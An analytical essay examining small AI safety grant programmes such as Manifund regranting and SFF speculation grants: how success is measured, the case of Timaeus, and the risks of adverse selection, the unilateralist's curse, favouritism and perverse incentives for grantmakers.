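The calculation treats each year's donations as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of its "impact equity" every year. The first row of the table below is Manifund's own result, and the other rows show the same calculation with different inputs.

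| Change to the calculation | Value of the $143,200 stake |
| --- | --- |
| None | $7.6 million |
| Timaeus gets 10% of the credit | $3.8 million |
| Only Resolution's guaranteed money counts | just under $5.2 million |
| Each yearly round sells 20% of the equity | $3.9 million |
| Each round sells 20%, and Timaeus gets half the credit | $9.8 million |

The claim fails if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit. It also narrowly fails if the calculation includes only the guaranteed $108 million of the grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

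Dilution is a more basic problem. When a startup sells new shares, its earlier investors own a smaller part of the company. If Timaeus had sold 20% of its equity in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original share. Manifund's figure of 53 measures how much the organisation's value grew, without subtracting this dilution. With 20% of the credit, the claim fails if Timaeus had sold more than about 12% in each round.

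On the other hand, 20% may be too little credit. Four of the seven founders Resolution named at launch came from Timaeus. If Timaeus deserves half the credit, the claim still holds easily. But the research directors report to Geoffrey Irving, who came from the UK AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Coefficient Giving might have funded him generously without Timaeus, or might not have made such a large grant to either group alone. The answer therefore depends mostly on Timaeus's share of the credit, which nobody can measure.

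Even a reliable percentage wouldn't measure the value of the research. A startup's share price reflects the profits investors expect, whereas the $160 million is what Coefficient Giving is paying for research that mostly hasn't happened yet. By Manifund's method, a team that achieved the same results with $10 million would look one-sixteenth as successful. The grant is some evidence in the team's favour, because it shows that a large funder expects a lot from them, but Resolution itself says that all of its research bets could fail.

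### Early money can attract later money

Later funding may also depend partly on who won the first grant. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared recent PhDs in the Netherlands who narrowly won an early-career grant of €250,000 with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups had nearly identical review scores, so luck largely decided who got the money.

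Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much grant money as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000, even excluding the first grant. But winning produced no measurable rise in their publications or citations. Part of the funding gap arose because fewer losers applied for the next major grant (40%, compared with 59% of the winners).

Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) found a similar but much weaker pattern across fourteen funding programmes. Near the cut-off, 20% of funded applicants later won another grant, compared with 18% of unfunded ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Overall, funded researchers applied again more often, but reviewers didn't consistently rate their later applications higher.

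These were much larger grants to people with doctorates, so neither study shows how much $10,000 would do for a newcomer to AI safety. But they are a reason not to treat a recipient's later fundraising as proof that the first funder chose well. A small grant might keep a good researcher from giving up, which would be valuable, or it might help one of two equally good researchers win money that the other would have received.

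### Would Timaeus have found the money anyway?

Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, told Richardson that the Manifund grant let the team start months earlier than it otherwise could have. He was also "pretty sure" that the grant played a significant role in securing later money, because other funders could see who had backed the work and why.

Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received the later money anyway. The team's 2023 application on Manifund supports his view. The team reported no other funding so far, but it already had requests pending with SFF and Lightspeed. It included Daniel Murfet, a professor with dozens of publications, and had just run a research summit with about 40 people in person and 140 online, so other funders had good reasons to take it seriously. The most plausible counterfactual effect is therefore an earlier start, which is the first effect Hoogland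 mentions.

The grant paid for a six-month test of developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. The team and its collaborators developed a way to estimate a model's complexity from how far its weights can change before its behaviour does. They used this to detect sudden changes in very small models and more gradual stages of development in larger ones. In a later funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus concluded that the approach was viable.

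That was a success by the grant's own standard, but it is harder to say how much the work will help with safety. Richardson said he wasn't well placed to judge the research agenda. The regrantor Adam Gleave, who praised the team's progress in 2024, said he hadn't had time to evaluate the research in depth.

Timaeus asked for $670,000 for the second project and received $80,680. In the final report, posted in August 2026, Hoogland acknowledged that much of the proposed work wasn't finished. Of the four research projects it had proposed, Timaeus never did the one on tricking models with very long prompts, and it never built the backdoor detector promised in another. A third contributed to a study that Timaeus didn't publish, though some of the ideas went into a different paper. The fourth led to a position paper and further research. Hoogland blamed the funding shortfall and changing priorities.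 Manifund's list of successes mentions the first grant but not this one.

### Grants that fitted the programme poorly

Richardson's 2025 review also covers three regrants that he thought didn't suit the programme. None was small:

- **Epoch AI**, which studies trends in AI, received $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner to develop a benchmark. The public proposal contained little information because the project was confidential. Epoch already had major funders, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might help companies build more capable AI.
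- **AI Safety & Society**, a publishing platform that launched as AI Frontiers, received $250,000 from Hendrycks. His own centre ran it. Richardson thought donors who wanted to support the centre could simply give to it directly.
- **SaferAI**, which works on AI risk management, received $100,000 from Gleave. Richardson feared that its relatively inexperienced leaders were expanding it too quickly.

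Chen noticed that these tended to be grants of $100,000 or more from a single, extremely busy regrantor to an established, well-funded organisation. He didn't think these traits made a grant bad, since a well-funded organisation may still use an extra dollar better than a new one, and people are often busy because they are competent.

Hendrycks objected that AI Frontiers had been public for only a couple of weeks, and suggested WMDP as a fairer example because it was similar but had had more time to show results. Gleave defended SaferAI as one of very few policy organisations in the EU to have gained any traction, and said it had few other funding options because it couldn't accept Open Philanthropy's money.

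Both replies are reasonable, and Gleave's directly answers the worry that SaferAI could easily find money elsewhere. Manifund later listed WMDP among its successes, even though the funding was a large grant from one busy regrantor to his own project. A useful result therefore doesn't show that the project needed regranting to get funded.

One of Richardson's favourite grants had a more ordinary outcome. Regrantors gave Gavin Leech $9,000 to update his survey of AI safety research, and other donors added more. The 2024 edition was about as comprehensive as the previous one but got roughly half the upvotes on LessWrong, and a planned version for policymakers never appeared. Richardson would still have funded it. Nanda, one of the two regrantors who funded it, was less sure it was a particularly good grant.

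### What happened to a whole set of grants?

Following up every grant from a given period avoids picking successes in hindsight. When BlueDot Impact announced larger grants, it said that its first 77 rapid grants had worked, but gave no figures on what the recipients achieved. The S-Process valuations of SFF's speculation grants usually come before much research is finished, so they are more like a second opinion on the applicant than a record of results.

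An older review of the LTFF comes closer. In 2021, Nuño Sempere looked at the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something. He searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each recipient and compared what he found with what the grant had seemed likely to achieve. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

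| Sempere's verdict | Money granted | Number of grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better than expected | $178,500 (22%) | 6 (26%) |
| About as good as expected | $147,250 (18%) | 5 (22%) |
| Less successful than hoped | $80,000 (10%) | 3 (13%) |
| Unsuccessful | $110,000 (13%) | 3 (13%) |
| Very little information found | $287,900 (36%) | 6 (26%) |
| All grants reviewed | $803,650 | 23 |

Eleven of the 23 grants did at least as well as expected. The success rate was between 48% and 74%, depending on how many of the six grants with very little information succeeded. Sempere at first assumed that recipients with little online presence had failed, but when he followed up on some of them, he found they had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

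Sempere made the judgements largely alone, after quick searches, and kept most of the individual assessments private to avoid embarrassing people. He did publish his assessment of a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles for videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but he said it was still unclear whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor.

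In those two rounds, the LTFF's committee funded community projects as well as research. Commenters told Sempere that the fund had already changed considerably by 2021. His figures are therefore a poor guide to the success rate of a Manifund regrant today.

He found that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better than those who hadn't, though he didn't give separate figures for the two groups. He suggested that this fits a system in which people first show what they can do unpaid and get funding later, but noted that such a system has drawbacks. Lin got his $2,500 that way, after building Neuronpedia's demo at his own expense. People who can't afford to work for free would need someone to pay for the first attempt.

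## Does quick, individual grantmaking fund the wrong people?

A funder who supports a newcomer's first attempt may know less about the newcomer than another funder who has already rejected them. A regrantor who decides alone within days might never learn of the rejection.

### Why a project may still need money

Adverse selection means that projects still seeking money tend to be ones that better-informed funders have already refused. In a hypothetical pool of 100 applicants, 30 deserve a grant, and a careful funder backs 80% of those 30 and 20% of the other 70. Of the 62 applicants still seeking money, only six deserve it, or about 10%. If the careful funder had looked at only half of the applicants, the share would be about 22%. The problem is therefore worst for projects that every funder has already seen.

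Linch (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, explained why funders often don't learn why an earlier funder refused an applicant. Linch was a volunteer grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which seldom published its reasons for refusing applicants, and other funders often didn't ask for them. Some assessments rested on private information. Writing up the reasons took time and could look like an attack on someone with less power, and the risk of public criticism might deter good applicants. Linch also worried that other funders would copy a subjective judgement instead of making their own.

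The post describes several refusals, with details changed to hide who was involved. An academic proposed a line of research that sounded new, but a respected scientist in a neighbouring field told Linch that it was a common one. Another applicant had produced nothing with an earlier LTFF grant and hadn't explained why. A colleague had heard rumours about a third applicant, and Linch investigated and found enough problems with the person's integrity to refuse. Other funders or private donors later paid for many of the projects in Linch's examples.

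Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them too, only more slowly. The manager looked into these grants and found that the LTFF had already refused several of the projects, and doubted that it would fund some of the others.

Linch's caution was sometimes needless. Linch once had minor concerns about an applicant's history and began to investigate, but another funder gave the applicant a grant first, apparently without the same checks. As far as Linch could later tell, none of the concerns came true.

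Linch chose these examples partly because they involved possible harm. The LTFF mostly refused projects because it didn't expect the results to justify the cost, and another funder can reasonably disagree about that. Manifund told its 2025 regrantors not to worry too much if Open Philanthropy had passed over a project, since Open Philanthropy might have been protecting its reputation, missing information or just wrong. Joel Becker thought two of his eight regrants had gone to projects that Open Philanthropy had more or less declined. He wrote in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* that he was the first donor to nearly all eight, and that most later raised significant money elsewhere.

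Linch also noted that a project heard about through very private networks is less likely to have applied to the existing funds. Adverse selection is therefore probably a small risk for a regrantor who offers money to a former student, and a larger one for a regrantor who browses public proposals that have gone unfunded for months.

### When one optimist is enough

The unilateralist's curse is a related problem. If any one of many funders can approve a project, the most optimistic funder decides, and that funder is often the one who has made a mistake.

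Suppose ten regrantors independently consider a harmful project, and each has a 10% chance of mistaking it for a good one. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, but a majority of them would almost never vote to fund it.

But the same calculation applies to an excellent project that only one regrantor in ten would recognise. Ten independent regrantors give it a 65% chance of being funded, while a majority vote would almost certainly turn it down. This is much of the case for regranting, and Linch accepted it, adding that funders who coordinate closely may all make the same mistake. So whether it is good to let many people each approve grants depends on how bad the bad projects are compared with how good the good ones are.

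### How much harm does a check have to prevent?

Austin Chen, Manifund's co-founder, replied under Linch's post that early funding for work on the long-term future is less like admitting students to Harvard than like investing in very young startups, where one Facebook makes up for 99 failures. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter, objected that an investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a bad grant can do further harm if, for example, the recipient alienates the people they are supposed to persuade or publishes dangerous information.

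Chen agreed that this could happen but didn't think it should weigh heavily. He gave two hypothetical distributions of outcomes for 100 projects. In both, 95 projects achieve roughly nothing. The last column of the table shows the outcomes with a check that stops three quarters of the harmful projects and, by mistake, one quarter of the successes.

| Projects that matter, out of 100 | Total if all are funded | Average total with the check |
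| --- | --- | --- |
| One success of +1,000, four harms of −100 | 1,000 − 400 = +600 | 750 − 100 = +650 |
| Two successes of +1,000, three harms of −1,000 | 2,000 − 3,000 = −1,000 | 1,500 − 750 = +750 |

In the first case the check gains only 50 points, or half a point per project examined. It would do more harm than good if it stopped over 30% of the successes instead of 25%, or if the delay reduced the value of the surviving successes by more than about 7%. In the second case it gains 1,750 points, so even a slow, clumsy check would be much better than none.

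Chen believes the first case is closer to reality, because the best projects do far more good than the worst do harm, and often look unpromising at the start. He cites his own company, the prediction market Manifold, which Y Combinator rejected before Scott Alexander's grants programme funded it. This example supports his claim about unpromising starts but not his claim about harm, and nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety grants do harm.

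However, a funder doesn't have to assume the same distribution for every grant. Three months of interpretability experiments by a beginner will probably waste some money at worst. A public campaign, or work with dangerous biological information, could go much worse even on a tiny budget. In *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, similarly says that grantmakers short of time should sometimes act after little investigation, but should be careful if a project could do large harm beyond wasting money.

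### Asking other funders first

Stein-Perlman calls adverse selection extremely important and says a good solution is often to ask other grantmakers who might know something. Alexander suggested a private channel where funders could ask for thoughts about an applicant. Linch replied that the LTFF was working on something similar. An LTFF colleague added that the fund had been sharing information with one Open Philanthropy team for about a year, though data protection made this hard for most applications.

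Chen thought such checks were worth making for grants above about $50,000. For smaller ones, each extra step delays the applicant's money until the slowest person replies. Funders that work in rounds can send one list of 40 names, but Manifund approves grants continuously and would have to interrupt someone each time. Manifund had consulted the LTFF or another funder, Lightspeed, on two of its first 20 or so grants.

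The type of project seems a better guide to a grant's risk than the amount of money. A size threshold is easy to apply, but a $5,000 grant can be more dangerous than a $100,000 one.

Private checks can also be unfair to applicants. One commenter argued that a funder who finds plagiarism should say so publicly, and that most of Linch's other examples were judgement calls which each funder should make independently. A private rumour can end someone's chances everywhere without their knowing why. Linch answered that funders should share only what the next funder couldn't easily find out, such as an expert's opinion of unfamiliar work or the result of an investigation into someone's character, and not a general verdict that a proposal was too weak or a poor opinion of research that anyone can read. That would protect applicants from most casual gossip, though they still couldn't reply to a false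 accusation they never heard about.

### Friends, founders and the Bay Area

Chen and Rachel Weinberg, who built Manifund's website, had just married, and each had a $50,000 budget in the 2023 programme. An anonymous commenter on Manifund's launch post asked whether Weinberg, who was young and had no record as a grantmaker, had received her budget because of the relationship.

Chen answered that the budgets let the two of them use their own site as regrantors and find its faults. They had told their main donor in advance, who had nominated the regrantors with $400,000 budgets, while Manifund's staff chose those with $50,000, including themselves. Weinberg agreed that it looked bad and said she had at first told Chen she didn't want the role. But making grants had led her to fix many small problems with the site, and she thought the money would otherwise have sat in a bank account.

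Other commenters suggested that $10,000 would have been enough to test the website. Chen replied that this would cover only one or two months of someone's salary, or a single grant. His answer explains why the two needed some money to give away, but not why they needed as much as the regrantors chosen for their judgement. Still, another commenter pointed out that the donor knew and had the most reason to object. Weinberg was later one of the four regrantors who funded Timaeus, the grant that Manifund is proudest of.

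The programme's narrow network probably affected more applicants than this one relationship did. A commenter saw no regrantors from Africa or Latin America and few from Asia, and argued that regrantors with similar contacts would find similar people. Manifund agreed that the group was heavily concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its own staff lived, and regretted having so few people from Britain. It invited applications from elsewhere. One regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America and that this had almost no effect on what they funded.

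By 2025, Manifund said it considered geographic coverage when choosing regrantors, naming Washington, London and China alongside the Bay Area. Its regrantors have since funded a group in Sydney. But several of the 2025 regrantors, including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, had earlier received Manifund grants. Manifund sees this as a sign that the programme finds good people. It also means that people who get into the network early help choose who is funded next, and equally able outsiders have to find another way to meet them.

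This is hard to fix without losing what makes regranting useful. A rule against regrantors funding people they know would have prevented Evan Hubinger's grant to Jesse Hoogland, for example.

### What do public write-ups cost applicants?

Manifund's main safeguard against favouritism is publicity. Readers of the launch post could question Weinberg's budget and look at the grants she had made. Publicity can also help recipients, and Hoogland thinks it helped Timaeus.

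Applicants give up some privacy in return. Ozzie Gooen thought some of the information on the site should eventually be visible only to donors, and mentioned a grant for medical expenses. Another commenter noted that searching for a very rare name will lead to the application, while someone called John Smith can stay hidden. The site could make names harder to find through search engines without hiding the grants from its own readers. Chen said he would ideally keep almost nothing private, but put the chance of a policy change within a year at about 30%.

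Publicity does less to prevent adverse selection, because a write-up gives one person's reasons for funding a project and rarely includes other people's reasons for declining. Becker left critical comments on proposals, which can warn the next regrantor, but few people will accuse an applicant of dishonesty on a public page. Public praise can also make a project look better supported than it is. Becker was somewhat encouraged that other regrantors endorsed or deferred to his reasoning on four projects. If they were deferring, a reader who counts several approvals may be counting one opinion several times.

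### Waiting for someone else to pay

Regrantors can also miss good people by being too careful with their budgets. In Richardson's review, Chen recalled that everyone thought Timaeus and Apollo Research were obviously good, but it wasn't clear whose budget the money should come from.

This funder chicken makes sense for one regrantor, who can save the money for someone less obvious, but it can hurt the applicant. Becker deliberately left some projects to people better placed to judge them, and more expert grantmakers funded them all. But a researcher with two months of savings could run out of money before such a grant arrived. Stein-Perlman thinks funders who always try to pay last are generally being uncooperative, though he says he doesn't know how they should divide the costs.

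### What do speculators gain by pleasing the judges?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ties each speculator's budget to how the next S-Process round evaluates their grants, which gives speculators a reason to investigate before they approve anything. SFF adds that a poor evaluation can hurt the reputation of both the speculator and the recipient.

The same rule gives speculators a reason to avoid people whom the recommenders are likely to dismiss. An unknown researcher with an odd idea may be worth funding, but the speculator's budget shrinks if the recommenders aren't convinced by the time they meet. A speculator who cares more about the grant than about future influence loses little by making it anyway, but one who hopes to keep making grants for years has more reason to choose safer ones.

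A commenter under SFF's forum announcement raised the opposite concern, that speculators may be drawn to projects that would do harm on average. If a grant's value can't fall below zero, a speculator loses no more on a harmful project than on a useless one, so even a small chance of a spectacular evaluation (10% in the commenter's example) may make the project attractive.

At the multiplier of 3 in SFF's example, this gamble would usually not be worth taking. A $50,000 grant can return at most $150,000, so a 10% chance of success is worth $15,000 of future budget. But if speculators were sharing a pot of $6 million, and the recommenders valued this grant as highly as all the others combined, its speculator would get $3 million, and a 10% chance of that is worth $300,000. If the other grants totaled $5 million, the recommenders would have to think this one did 100 times as much good per dollar.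 That seems unlikely, but subtracting points for harmful grants would remove the incentive to gamble.

In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served as an SFF recommender, credits the fund with getting people to cooperate instead of gaming the system, and with shutting out those who try to game it. This is reassuring on deliberate abuse, but a speculator can drift towards safe choices without gaming anything.

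The rule also works only as well as the recommenders' judgement. Stein-Perlman, a recommender in the 2026 round, criticised the round in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026). He read none of the roughly 200 applications in full because they were so long. Many recommenders were new to grantmaking and lacked information that professionals had about the applicants, and nobody was responsible for following applicants from year to year. He suggested that SFF might not be set up to deal with adverse selection. Another recommender from the round endorsed the criticism.

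SFF replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and had divided up the closer investigations. Stein-Perlman himself called the funding decisions moderately good and thought SFF did much more good than harm. But if SFF's recommenders don't know why another funder refused someone, speculators can't learn from the recommenders' decisions to ask about such refusals.

### Who can overrule a speculator?

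Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure and helped design the speculation grants, thinks SFF has become too cautious. In a 2026 conversation with Chen, *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said SFF had blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations during that year's round. By his account, about 25 organisations had expected the money, and he guessed the delayed grants totalled between $3 million and $10 million. He considered this a serious failure.

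Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May 2026, according to SFF's reply to Stein-Perlman, so the scheme as a whole kept running. One enthusiastic funder could also do real damage in advocacy, which makes some central control easier to defend. But banning the whole category is a crude form of control, because it stops careful groups along with reckless ones. Organisations that had planned around a quick grant also suffered from a change they couldn't have predicted.

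### Should large funders repay early ones?

In 2026 a commenter on Manifund's post about early donations proposed a way to stop funders waiting for one another. If a small funder gave an organisation $50,000 and Coefficient Giving later awarded it $500,000, $50,000 of that award would go back to the small funder to use for someone else. The small funder would then have a reason to back projects it expects Coefficient Giving to support, instead of leaving them alone.

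Coefficient Giving would spend no more than before. The organisation would end up with $500,000 instead of $550,000 but could start months earlier, and a funder with $1 million a year could use the same money several times. SFF already does something similar when it deducts a speculation grant from the later award. Someone replying in the same discussion preferred that large funders informally repay anyone who had backed an excellent project early. The commenters understood that Lightcone Commons, Habryka's alternative to SFF, would by default restore an early funder's budget but not increase it.

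Repayment would probably have helped with Timaeus and Apollo, where regrantors agreed about the quality but hesitated over the cost. It would help less with a newcomer whom Coefficient Giving is unlikely ever to fund, or with a group like SaferAI that can't take its money. An early funder wouldn't be repaid for those grants, however good they were, and so would have a new reason to prefer applicants whom Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, already likes.
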